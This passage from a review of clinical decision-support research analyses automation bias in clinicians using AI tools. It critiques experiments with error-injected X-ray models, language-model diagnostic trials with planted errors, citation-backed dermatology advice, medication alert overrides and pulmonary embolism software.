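Both results could also arise if readers were less inclined to call women back in the second round, since they would then miss more cancers and clear more normal mammograms whatever the program displayed. Every reader worked without the software first, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the program from that of the order of the rounds.

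The eye-tracking gives some support to the automation-bias explanation. On the cancers that the program missed, readers' eyes paused on 0.44 points a second, against 0.47 when they worked alone. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers as finding no change in gaze when the program was right. A general reluctance to call women back would not obviously produce that pattern. But the difference is small, and readers can look at a tumour without recognising it, so it probably accounts for only part of the missed cancers. Readers also made slightly shorter pauses on wrongly marked normal mammograms, 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. (AuntMinnie attributes this to the missed cancers, but the researchers' own abstract gives it for the false alarms.)

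RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* describes another eye-tracking study, in which AI support improved cancer detection and drew radiologists' attention to suspicious areas. The findings above therefore don't show that the software harms readers on average. This shift in attention could help when the program marks the right place but do harm when it marks nothing.

### Newborns' abdominal X-rays

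Few experiments deliberately give children's clinicians wrong advice, and none seem to have done so with school nurses. Developers of software for children's care more often test whether it helps on average. For example, HLTH (2025) reports on a program from Asan Medical Center in South Korea that detects a perforated bowel on newborns' X-rays. With its help, staff accuracy rose from 82.5% to 86.6%, and agreement between readers rose from 71% to 86%.

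Accuracy may rise by four percentage points despite considerable automation bias. In 100 readings, the software might correct ten of the readers' mistakes and lead them to make six new ones. Higher agreement between readers does not rule out bias either, because readers who all follow the same program will agree with each other even when it is wrong.

Lee and colleagues (2026), from the same hospital, then ran an experiment on what happens when the software makes mistakes. In *Expertise modulates automation bias and sentinel behavior in human-AI collaborative diagnosis*, they studied pneumoperitoneum, air that has leaked into the abdomen, usually through a hole in the bowel. It is an emergency, and a newborn with it may need surgery within hours. The paper was under revision at *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2026, so its numbers may still change.

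The researchers trained a reliable version of an AI model on correct labels. For a second, error-injected version, they deliberately labelled other things as leaked air, including drains, medical devices and gas within the bowel wall. A paediatric radiologist selected these examples so that the model would make plausible mistakes. On the X-rays in the experiment, the reliable model was right in 35 of 40 cases and the error-injected model in 20 of 44.

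Fourteen doctors took part: six paediatric radiologists with an average of 16 years' experience, three neonatologists (specialists in newborn care) with ten, and five radiology residents with two. Each read 125 X-rays from 11 hospitals over two sessions six weeks apart, for 1,750 readings in total. Forty of the X-rays showed leaked air, a far higher proportion than would be usual on a newborn ward. The readers did not know that there were two models.

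| Readers | Right without software (41 X-rays) | Accepted the reliable model's errors (5 X-rays) | Accepted the error-injected model's errors (24 X-rays) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six paediatric radiologists | 90.2% | 6 of 30 (20%) | 21 of 144 (14.6%) |
| Three neonatologists | 85.4% | 5 of 15 (33.3%) | 6 of 72 (8.3%) |
| Five radiology residents | 85.9% | 13 of 25 (52%) | 22 of 120 (18.3%) |

Lee and colleagues conclude that a highly reliable model induces automation bias in trainees, while a flawed one makes experts more vigilant. They call this vigilance "sentinel behavior" and cite as evidence that the neonatologists overrode 66 of the 72 wrong suggestions from the error-injected model.

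### Whether reliability caused the bias

All three groups accepted a larger share of errors from the reliable model, as the theory of complacency predicts. But the two models made their errors on different X-rays. A well-trained model is likely to fail on images that are ambiguous to everybody. The error-injected model failed partly because it had been trained to mistake drains and devices for air. An experienced doctor may find a drain easy to recognise. The residents may therefore have accepted more of the reliable model's errors because those X-rays were harder.

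Lee and colleagues estimated that accuracy in the experiment varied much more between X-rays than between readers, with variances of 3.83 and 0.15 respectively on the log-odds scale. A reader with an 86% chance of being right on an X-ray of typical difficulty would have about a 46% chance on one that was one standard deviation harder. A reader one standard deviation less able would have about an 81% chance on the typical X-ray. Five hard X-rays could therefore produce an acceptance rate like the residents' 52% without any automation bias.

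The researchers cannot tell how many of the residents' 13 wrong answers came from the model's advice and how many the residents would have given anyway, because nobody read the five crucial X-rays without software. They describe the study as a crossover, but no X-ray appeared in more than one condition. The 14 readers and 125 X-rays make exactly 1,750 readings, so each doctor read each X-ray once.

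Their explanation also requires readers to have formed a different opinion of each model. The readers thought they were using a single program, so they could have come to trust one model's suggestions more than the other's only if they saw each model's X-rays in runs long enough to notice the difference.

The comparison between residents and paediatric radiologists is fairer, because both groups read the same five X-rays. The residents accepted 52% of the wrong suggestions and the radiologists 20%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.016). Inexperience seems to make readers more likely to accept wrong advice, as it did in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. But the residents might have done worse than the radiologists on these five X-rays even without advice. The gap between the groups was only about four points on the 41 X-rays they read alone, but it could well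 be wider on difficult ones.

The evidence for sentinel behaviour is weaker. Readers could only answer air or no air, so anyone who overrode a wrong suggestion gave the right answer. The neonatologists were right in 91.7% of these readings, compared with 85.4% when they read X-rays without software. The radiologists were right in 85.4%, compared with 90.2% without software, and the residents in 81.7%, compared with 85.9%. All three groups stayed within about six points of their unaided accuracy, roughly as one would expect if they had largely ignored the error-injected model.

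In the main statistical analysis, the neonatologists improved relative to the radiologists, with an odds ratio of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 13.77). Leaving out any one of the three neonatologists reduced the ratio to between 2.04 and 2.64. Three neonatologists who happened to be good at spotting drains would produce the same result, and Lee and colleagues call the finding hypothesis-generating.

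Readers accepted wrong suggestions less often with the reliable model than with the error-injected one. They caught a smaller share of the reliable model's errors, but it made far fewer. Residents accepted a wrong suggestion in 13 of the 200 readings they made with the reliable model (6.5%) and in 22 of the 220 they made with the error-injected model (10%). For the radiologists, the rates were 2.5% and 8%.

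To test whether reliable software increases automation bias, researchers could show two groups of residents the same X-ray with the same wrong suggestion. One group would see it after 50 mostly correct suggestions, and the other after 50 suggestions that were often wrong. A third group would read the X-ray without software. If the first group accepted the wrong suggestion more often than the second, the X-ray could not explain the difference. Human-factors research makes such a result plausible, but this experiment was not designed to show it.

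### False reassurance, reading time and heatmaps

The error-injected model reported air in 18 X-rays that had none (false alarms) and missed real air in six (false reassurances). The neonatologists and paediatric radiologists accepted 27 of 162 false alarms but none of the 54 false reassurances. The residents accepted both at about the same rate: 17 of 90 false alarms and 5 of 30 false reassurances. A false reassurance is much worse than a false alarm because it may delay surgery for a newborn with a perforated bowel.

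The experienced doctors' results here are the reverse of what Taib and colleagues found in breast screening, where veterans missed many cancers that the software had not marked. The tasks may explain the difference. A screening reader searches a whole image for a small abnormality that most women do not have, while a neonatologist answers a single question about a baby who is probably already ill. The six missed cases may also have been obvious ones that only a sabotaged model would miss. With only six X-rays, the estimate of how much more likely the residents were to be misled by false reassurance is extremely uncertain, with a confidence interval for the odds ratio of 1.5 to 2,239.

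Doctors took longer to finish a reading when they disagreed with the software than when they agreed with it. Paediatric radiologists took 1.77 times as long, neonatologists 1.95 times and residents 1.49 times. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so the times do not show that neonatologists deliberated differently from the others. Lee and colleagues reported the delays in seconds in an earlier draft, but withdrew those figures because they could not reproduce them from the data.

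Readers slowed down less when they disagreed with advice from the error-injected model. The researchers take this as a sign that readers had learned to distrust that model during the session. The same thing would happen if its mistakes were easier to spot, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

Readers could also open a heatmap, an overlay that highlights the parts of the image that most influenced the model. On X-rays where either model was wrong, residents opened it in 54% of readings, paediatric radiologists in 34% and neonatologists in 17%. Lee and colleagues conclude that experts used the heatmap to refute the software, while it often reinforced trainees' over-reliance.

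The accuracy figures do not support this. Residents were right in 78.2% of the readings in which they opened the heatmap and 73.1% of those in which they did not. For radiologists, the figures were 81.7% and 86.0%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Neonatologists were right in all 15 readings in which they opened the heatmap, but also in 61 of the 72 in which they did not. If their 11 mistakes had fallen at random across all 87 readings, there would be about a one in nine chance that none fell on those 15.

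Readers also chose when to open the heatmap. A resident might open it because she is unsure, and a neonatologist because she has already spotted the model's mistake and wants to see what caused it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that researchers would have to randomise who sees a heatmap to learn whether heatmaps help.

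## Randomised and reader studies of advice from language models

In the newborn X-ray experiment, doctors could open a heatmap to see which part of an image had influenced the program. A language model's advice can include written reasons, and some systems add references. A doctor can examine these more closely than a heatmap, but they may also persuade her to accept wrong advice.

### How this advice differs from an alert

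Unlike a dose checker, which covers a fixed list of drugs and dangers, a language model will answer almost any question, including those on subjects it handles badly, and its wrong answers usually read as smoothly as its right ones. The answer also depends on what the doctor types. If she asks about a feverish baby and leaves out that he was born at 30 weeks, the reply may suit a full-term baby and give no sign that a fact is missing. Omission errors are also harder to define. When a model lists four possible diagnoses, the doctor can easily assume the list is complete.

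*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* calls explanations a key strength of these models because they can help physicians verify a suggested diagnosis. But Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they were reading, even though the explanations contained errors. They also warn that a model's written reasoning may be an after-the-fact justification that omits the information that produced the answer. A doctor who finds the reasoning sound may therefore overestimate how thoroughly she has checked the diagnosis.

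Experience seems to offer some protection. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university article about research on explanations from language models, reports that physicians tended to use the explanations to check their own thinking, while laypeople and less experienced clinicians were more likely to adopt the explanations as their own. Physicians also deferred more when they saw the model's suggestion before forming a view.

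### Physicians trained in AI literacy

The most direct test of automation bias with a language model took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them, and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could use conventional references and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

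The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other 22, they inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes these errors as clinically significant and reports that about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT.

Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from marked the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with unchanged advice averaged 84.9%, and the group with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Scores for the leading diagnosis alone were 90.5% and 76.1%. These are shares of the available marks, not of correct diagnoses, because under the trial's registry entry on MedPath,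 a reasonable alternative could earn half marks.

The averages understate the drop in scores on cases with planted errors, because half of the second group's cases had none. If that group did as well as the other on its three sound cases, it must have averaged about 62% on the three flawed ones (2 × 73.3 − 84.9 = 61.7), a drop of 23 points. But physicians who noticed an error may also have begun to doubt the sound advice, so some of the loss may have come from the sound cases.

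The trial had no group without access to ChatGPT, so the difference combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of right advice, as in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. The paper attributes the whole difference to automation bias, but the design cannot show that automation bias caused all of it.

The trial also does not test whether the course made physicians less vulnerable to the planted errors, because every participant had taken it. The result shows only that trained physicians can still be vulnerable. To test the course, researchers would have to give the same errors to untrained physicians. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 participants, likewise enrolled only physicians who had received training.

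### An assistant that cites its sources

Qazi and colleagues wrote the errors themselves. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, instead used errors that a model had made on its own. They also collected each physician's answer before showing the advice, so both of the rates defined earlier can be calculated from their data.

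Their assistant, CORA, searches 72 European dermatology guidelines and a textbook before it answers. One language model checks whether the passages are sufficient. If they are not, it rewrites the query and searches again, up to three rounds in all. The ten most relevant passages then go to a second model, Llama 4 Scout, which chooses an answer and lists the passages it used.

Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. Twenty of them had at least ten years' experience after specialist training. For each question, they first chose an answer alone. They then saw CORA's answer with its cited passages, marked whether each passage supported it, and kept or changed their own answer. The invitations did not disclose that CORA would sometimes be wrong.

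Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. The paper's counts give a full breakdown of the 736 decisions, with the first and last rows calculated by subtraction.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right at the end | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 | 17 |
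| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 | 61 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 | 44 |

The adoption rate for correct advice was 64.3% (110 of 171), and the retention rate for correct judgement was 64.6% (31 of 48). These are almost exactly the rates of the invented nurse who told right from wrong "fairly well". Like the nurse, the physicians did better than they had alone but worse than the program. If they had always followed CORA, they would have been right 87.5% of the time.

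Most of that gap came from under-reliance. The physicians stayed wrong in 61 cases where CORA offered the right answer, and switched from a right answer to CORA's wrong one in 17. Without those 17 errors, accuracy would still have reached only about 85%.

Chanda and colleagues report 23 harmful reversals, six more than the retention rate accounts for. In those six, the physician abandoned a right answer that CORA had also given. The paper does not comment on them. Perhaps the physician doubted the answer after reading a cited passage, or clicked on the wrong option. These physicians were not following wrong advice, so at most 17 of the reversals could reflect automation bias.

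Everyone answered alone first and with CORA second, so some of the improvement could have come from thinking again, as Chanda and colleagues acknowledge. But the last row of the table shows that when CORA was wrong too, physicians corrected none of their 44 wrong answers. Those questions were probably harder than average, but if thinking again had corrected many mistakes, it should have corrected a few of these. No group received the passages alone, so the design leaves open whether physicians benefited from CORA's answer or from reading the passages.

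### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

The physicians were much more likely to change their answer when they thought the citations supported CORA's. When CORA was right and they had been wrong, they switched in 93 of 121 cases (76.9%) where they judged at least one citation supportive, and in 17 of 50 (34.0%) where they judged none supportive. When CORA was wrong and they had been right, they kept their answer in 8 of 23 cases (34.8%) where they judged at least one citation supportive, and in 23 of 25 (92.0%) where they judged none supportive.

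When physicians thought a citation supported CORA's answer, they accepted 77% of its right answers and 65% of its wrong ones, so they did little to distinguish between the two. When they saw no such support, they accepted 34% of right answers and 8% of wrong ones. Of the 17 decisions in which physicians were misled, 15 involved a citation they considered supportive.

If a model's answer is wrong, no passage can have established it. Chanda and colleagues suggest that passages were often about the right disease or drug but lacked the fact that would settle the question. In children's care, there are many opportunities to mistake a relevant passage for one that supports the answer. Suppose a doctor asks for a newborn's dose of an antibiotic, and the model gives a wrong figure with a link to a genuine guideline. The guideline covers the same drug and infection, but a hurried doctor may not notice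 that it is for older children.

It was still sensible for physicians to treat a supportive citation as a reason to switch to CORA's answer. In the 219 cases where either the physician or CORA was right, but not both, CORA was right in 121 of the 144 with apparent support from a citation (84%) and 50 of the 75 without it (67%). Judged by accuracy alone, physicians should have relied on CORA more, even where they saw no support.

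It is less clear whether the citations caused the deference. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those it had already convinced may have rated them generously. Physicians who were guessing at first might also have been more willing both to see support in the passages and to change their answer. The researchers did not randomise the quality of the citations, and no group saw CORA's answers without them. The 34.8% figure is based on 23 decisions, with a confidence interval from 17.2% to 52.6%.

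Research by Ding and colleagues, which Chanda and colleagues cite, makes a causal effect plausible. Citations raised people's trust in a language model's answers even when the researchers had picked the citations at random. However, the participants were not experts, and they reported their trust instead of making decisions. Chanda and colleagues propose a better experiment, which would pair right and wrong answers with passages that prove them, passages that only match the topic, passages that contradict them, or no passages.

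The study design also favoured CORA in some ways. The researchers used only the 45.5% of questions in their collection for which the search had found enough material. They hid the names of the guidelines and textbook, so physicians could not judge a source by its title, and asked the physicians not to consult anything else. The questions were all about dermatology and had a fixed set of answers, and there was no patient to examine.

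Llama 4 Scout is a fairly weak model by current standards. Chanda and colleagues chose it because a clinic can run it on its own computers and keep control of identifiable patient data. CORA answered 93.0% of the 2,207 questions in their benchmark correctly when it ran on GPT-5 instead, but no physicians used that version.

### From GPT-4 to newer models

The early trials gave little reason to expect such gains. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some physicians access to GPT-4 alongside conventional resources. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Bokov and colleagues report that in a second trial by Goh and colleagues, on decisions about patients' care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer.

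Recent results are more favourable. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes a randomised crossover study in which 101 American physicians worked on cases that generalists had referred to specialists for advice. The physicians used conventional resources, GPT-5.4, or any tool they liked, and performed better in both arms that allowed AI. The gap was wider between physicians who used an AI tool and those who did not, but this comparison was not randomised, so the physicians who chose to use AI may have differed in skill or effort.

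In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 scenarios and could revise them after reading a model's recommendation. The share of plans that followed guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. Revision moved 25.5% of plans into a better category and 3.0% into a worse one, and major deviations from guidelines fell from 2.0% to 1.0%. If each scenario produced one plan, major deviations fell from four to two, which is too few to say much about serious harm. Like the 6% that Friedman and colleagues found, the 3.0% is a share of all cases, so it does not measure automation bias.

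The same physicians left 22.1% of their plans unchanged for ordinary clinic cases, but only 7.5% for specialist cases. Their original plans for unfamiliar cases often omitted tests or treatments, so they had more to gain from advice on those cases. They were presumably also less able to spot mistakes in the advice, because they knew less about the subject. A family doctor who rarely sees seriously ill infants is in a similar position.

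Students can gain the most from a model's advice. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 participants, students who had a model gave the correct leading diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for students without one. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and 0%. Students who would not have reached that diagnosis alone are unlikely to recognise when the model suggests it wrongly.

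These participants all worked on written cases, but *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that clinicians treating patients in Nairobi clinics also made fewer errors with a language model.

### What is known about children's clinicians

No published trial appears to have compared the decisions of paediatricians or children's nurses with and without a language model. Researchers have instead tested models on paediatric cases and, in some studies, compared the results with those of professionals working separately. Del Monte, Barolo and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic efficacy of large language models in the pediatric emergency department*, made this comparison using emergency cases at a children's hospital in Turin. *Performance of large language models in neonatal resuscitation assessments versus healthcare providers* made a similar comparison for the care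 of newborns who need help to breathe. Jung, Phillipi and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of large language models in generating differential diagnosis from clinical presentation*, gave models written descriptions of 164 cases from a paediatric radiology textbook.

Such tests can show where a model is weak, which a hospital would want to know before buying it. They cannot measure adoption or retention rates, because nobody receives the advice. A model can also do well alone and still give little help to the people using it. In Goh and colleagues' first trial, a model that scored 92% alone made hardly any difference to the physicians who had access to it. The neonatal study cites that finding as a reason for caution.

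A textbook case also includes the relevant facts already selected. On a ward, someone has to notice that a baby is feeding less, ask the mother when this began, and decide that the information is worth typing in. Errors at this stage would spoil even a perfect model's advice, and tests of the model alone don't measure them.

### Whether better models reduce harm

A more accurate model gives users fewer wrong answers to accept, but they may accept a larger share of them. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, puts this into a formula for a simulation of nurses' decisions:

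predicted error = reliance × (1 − accuracy of the AI)

Reliance in the simulation varies with the AI's accuracy, the nurse's experience and the difficulty of the task. Tajima fitted the simulation to nine data points from three experiments, so its exact predictions deserve little weight. The formula counts errors that come from following the software, but omits those that a nurse makes herself and fails to correct because she rejects good advice. Errors of the second kind were much more common in the CORA study.

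The CORA figures allow a fuller, though still rough, calculation. CORA was wrong in 12.5% of the 736 decisions. If the same physicians had used a version that was wrong in 7%, about the benchmark error rate with GPT-5, and errors had fallen in the same proportion whether the physician was first right or wrong, the 48 cases in which only the physician was right would have shrunk to about 27. If every remaining error had also come with a convincing citation, and physicians had deferred to the model in 65% of those cases, as they did before, they would have abandoned 17 or 18 right answers, no fewer than with the original version.

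They would nevertheless make fewer mistakes in total. The better model would be right on about 190 of the 215 questions they first got wrong, up from 171. If they accepted 77% of that advice, as they did when a citation seemed supportive, they would correct about 146 answers instead of 110, and total errors would fall from 128 to about 92. Even if they deferred to the model in all 27 cases where only they were right, they would make about 102 errors.

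Better models therefore probably do reduce the number of wrong decisions, and the recent trials support this. Whether they reduce harm as much depends on how serious each error is, which the CORA data do not show. There is weaker evidence that the errors better models still make are harder to notice. It consists mainly of the 23 decisions with apparently supportive citations and the residents who accepted half of a reliable X-ray program's errors. The researchers did not separate the model's persuasiveness from the difficulty of the question in either case. No experiment described here gave comparable doctors the same wrong answer from a weaker and a stronger model.

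If better models weaken the human check, a hospital may eventually do better without it for some tasks. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026), which summarises a *JAMA* article, raises the possibility that a physician's supervision sometimes lowers accuracy. In the CORA study, it lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. But those physicians were choosing among set answers to questions that already contained all the available facts, so they could not add what a clinician learns by examining a child.

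## Records and field trials of systems in use

In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, medical students missed 78% of dangerous medicines when the software failed to flag them. Hospital doctors seem to behave differently, since they override most of the medication alerts they receive. Both findings can hold because the students had no alert for the medicines they missed, whereas the doctors were responding to alerts.

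### How often doctors override alerts

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of alerts in real use. Doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of the alerts, depending on the study. In many of the studies, pharmacists or physicians then reviewed patients' records and judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

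| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63.4–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
| Kidney function | 74.4–97.1% | 27–87.5% |

The ranges are wide partly because each research team wrote its own criteria. A team could count an override as appropriate if the doctor had given a good reason, such as "will monitor", though the doctor may not have followed through. Overrides can do harm. All five studies that looked for adverse drug events found more after inappropriate overrides. At one children's hospital, staff dismissed alerts about a 39-fold overdose.

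In two of the studies in the review, both done in intensive care in 2016 and 2017, the override rate was a poor guide to how often doctors wrongly dismissed alerts. In one, doctors overrode 93% of dose alerts and reviewers judged 88.8% of the overrides appropriate, so doctors wrongly dismissed about 10% of all dose alerts. In the other, doctors overrode 96.8% and reviewers judged only 43.9% of the overrides appropriate, so doctors wrongly dismissed about 54%.

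There is much less evidence from children's hospitals. Poly and colleagues list two studies from university paediatric hospitals, where doctors overrode 68.7% and 72% of drug-interaction alerts. The data date from 2001 to 2006, and the review does not report how many of these overrides were appropriate. Neither study covers doses, the main worry in children's prescribing. Doctors elsewhere said they overrode some dose alerts because the alert depended on a weight that was missing from the record, a reason especially relevant to children.

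In *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020) analysed a larger and more recent log from a Seoul emergency department that treats all ages. Over 18 months, the program raised 102,887 alerts, about 14 for every 100 orders, and doctors overrode 63.8%. Two-thirds of the alerts concerned doses, and paediatrics was among the three specialties that triggered the most. Doctors overrode 57% of alerts for the most urgent patients and 69% for the least urgent. They may have been weighing the harm an error might do, but alerts about very sick patients may also be relevant more often.

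### What an override rate leaves out

In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) returned to the same department to assess whether the alerts themselves had been right. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse checked 382 alerts against the patients' records.

| | Relevant alerts | Irrelevant alerts |
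|---|---|---|
| Doctor followed the alert | 13 | 8 |
| Doctor overrode it | 15 | 340 |
| Reviewers could not judge the response | 0 | 6 |

The order that triggers an alert is the doctor's first judgement, so these counts give rough versions of the two rates defined earlier. When the alert was relevant, doctors changed their faulty order in 13 of 28 cases, an adoption rate of 46%. When the alert was irrelevant, they kept a sound order in 340 of the 348 cases that the reviewers could judge, a retention rate of 98%. They were about 20 times as likely to follow a relevant alert as an irrelevant one, whereas the invented nurse who told right from wrong "fairly well" was only about twice as likely.

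On these figures, doctors showed hardly any automation bias towards the alerts that appeared. But they responded appropriately to 353 of the 382 alerts, and a doctor who never read an alert would have done so for 354, because 93% of the alerts were irrelevant. A high rate of appropriate responses is therefore not enough to show good judgement. The doctors did not heed relevant alerts for 15 of the 28 patients who had them.

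Park and colleagues chose 20 medicines whose alerts doctors often overrode and left out drug interactions, so the sample was not typical. The reviewers agreed only moderately on which alerts were relevant (κ = 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less well on whether the doctor's response was appropriate (κ = 0.28). Of the 356 patients, 58 were aged 20 or under.

The review also found that the override log missed many overrides. The log counted 182 alerts, about half the sample, as accepted because the doctor had deleted or changed the order. But the doctor often prescribed the same thing again within 48 hours. Park and colleagues counted these cases as overrides, which raised the total from 200 to 355. At least 155 of the 182 apparent acceptances were therefore overrides. A hospital that relied on its log would have greatly overestimated how often its doctors followed the alerts.

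### Why doctors can override most alerts and still rely on the program

An alert interrupts a doctor who has already decided what to prescribe. She may know the patient and the drug, and she has probably dismissed the same warning many times. In the experiments, about half or more of the advice was right, and it often concerned an X-ray or a diagnosis the participant was unsure about. Most people would follow advice more often under those conditions.

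Override logs also do not record omission errors, such as the medicines that Lyell and colleagues' students missed. A high override rate therefore does not rule out automation bias.

Suppose doctors at a children's hospital write 10,000 orders, of which 100 contain a dangerous error. The program raises 1,000 alerts, but only 70 concern those errors, and it raises none for the other 30. The doctors override 950 alerts. Without the program, they would reread their orders and catch 15 of those 30 errors. Because they expect a warning about anything dangerous, they catch only five. Automation bias has let ten more dangerous orders through, but the override rate would be 95% whether the doctors caught five of those errors or 15.

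Too many alerts might even strengthen doctors' reliance on the program to catch dangerous orders. A doctor who has seen it flag harmless doses all morning could reasonably assume that it would flag a lethal one. A hospital could test this conjecture by auditing a sample of orders that triggered no alert, on wards with many alerts and wards with few.

### Radiologists and lung clots

Researchers need to follow the same program through many decisions to see how reliance on it changes over years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, a working paper by Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), follows software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot blocking an artery in the lungs. An American hospital system introduced the software at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. The researchers compared its results with radiologists' reports on 117,063 scans, read by 389 radiologists before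 and after its introduction.

When the program found a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and displayed an orange alert with a picture of the suspicious area. Otherwise, it left the scan where it was in the queue and displayed a grey mark. Radiologists initially rejected about 30% of the positive flags. By the second year, they rejected 12–13%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. They disagreed with 2–3% of the negative results throughout.

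Agreement of 97% need not indicate deference, because clots are uncommon enough that careful radiologists would agree about as often. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patients scanned have a clot and that the program finds 88 of them, a typical result for such software. It flags about 107 scans in all and gives the other 893 a negative result, 12 of them wrongly. A perfect radiologist would agree with 98.7% of those negative results, while one who never looked at the scans would agree with 100%, a difference of only 1.3 percentage points.

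In about 16 of every 1,000 scans, radiologists diagnosed a clot after the program had found none, so they were evidently still looking for clots themselves. Some of these diagnoses may have been wrong. Among the patients who had another scan within 30 days, both the radiologist and the program found no clot on the second scan in 54%, though treatment could have dissolved some clots by then.

The fall in rejected flags is harder to interpret because several explanations would produce the same curve. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have seen from patients' later care that the flags were usually right, and learned to trust them. The radiologists may equally have started checking less closely, or the hospital may have given them reasons to agree, such as fear of being blamed for a missed clot.

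The developer also changed the software's display by integrating it more closely with the queue and the image viewer, although the core functions stayed the same. Many of the radiologists reading scans in the second year of the AI period had also not been there in the first, since the average radiologist appeared in the records for only 1.7 years of that period. A change in the type of patient is a less likely explanation, since the same fall appears among emergency patients alone.

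The program flagged 10.7% of scans. If that share was constant, rejecting 12% of flags instead of 30% would add about 1.9 diagnoses per 100 scans, whether the extra acceptances were right or wrong. But the share of scans with a diagnosed clot hardly changed, from 10.1% before the software to 10.3% with it, and the monthly figures show no obvious rise. Perhaps the program raised fewer false alarms over time, which would reduce rejections without any change in the radiologists. However, the monthly figures vary between 7% and 14%, so a rise of two points could go unnoticed.

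Individual radiologists differed greatly. In the first year, the most sceptical 5% rejected at least 65% of positive flags. That threshold fell to about 30% by the second year and was back near 50% by the fifth, which does not look like a steady rise in complacency. However, the median radiologist read only 5.4 of these scans a month and would see about seven positive flags a year, so one or two rejections would greatly change her rejection rate.

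Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the program's picture of the suspected clot. One group did so for 8% of alerts and another for 45%, but both agreed with about 81% of positive flags. The researchers interpret the first group as bypassing the program and the second as checking it. If they are right, radiologists can have the same agreement rate whether they bypass the program or check it.

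Patients' death rates were roughly unchanged, but this is weak evidence of safety because the program and the radiologist disagreed on only about 3% of scans, so even serious mistakes in those cases would hardly change the overall rate. A better test would be for independent radiologists to reread scans from each year in which the radiologist had accepted the program's flag. If the share of these scans without a clot had risen, the radiologists had become less careful, but if it had stayed the same or fallen, they had probably learned when to trust the program.

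The patients were 60 years old on average, and lung clots are rare in children, but the arithmetic of negative results also applies to children. If a disease affects one child in a hundred, a clinician who always accepts a negative result will be right at least 99% of the time, even if the program misses every case.

### Deaths at two children's hospitals

Rates of agreement do not measure whether patients do better. Two early studies in American children's hospitals compared death rates before and after doctors began to order drugs and tests by computer, and found opposite results. In 2005, Han and colleagues reported that deaths among children transferred to a Pittsburgh hospital had risen from 2.8% to 6.6%. In 2010, Longhurst and colleagues reported that deaths at Stanford's children's hospital had fallen by about a fifth.

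Automation bias is an unlikely explanation for the rise in Pittsburgh. An order system can harm a child by delaying a drug, even if it gives no advice. Before the change, staff could prepare treatment while a critically ill child was still on the way. Afterwards, doctors could not enter orders until the child had arrived and been registered. The hospital also moved drugs from the wards to a central pharmacy and introduced the whole system within days. Stanford's staff could learn from earlier hospitals' mistakes, and they prepared sets of common orders in advance.

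Neither study had a control group, so other changes at the hospitals could have affected deaths. Han and colleagues also studied only children transferred for specialist care, whereas Longhurst and colleagues studied the whole hospital. The two studies are mainly useful as a warning against attributing a change in outcomes to how clinicians treat advice when the software has also changed who does what and how long the work takes.

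### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Researchers in Kenya have studied AI Consult, a language-model system, in both a staged introduction and a randomised trial. It is part of the patient record at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who complete three years of training and a supervised year of practice, see most patients there, including many children.

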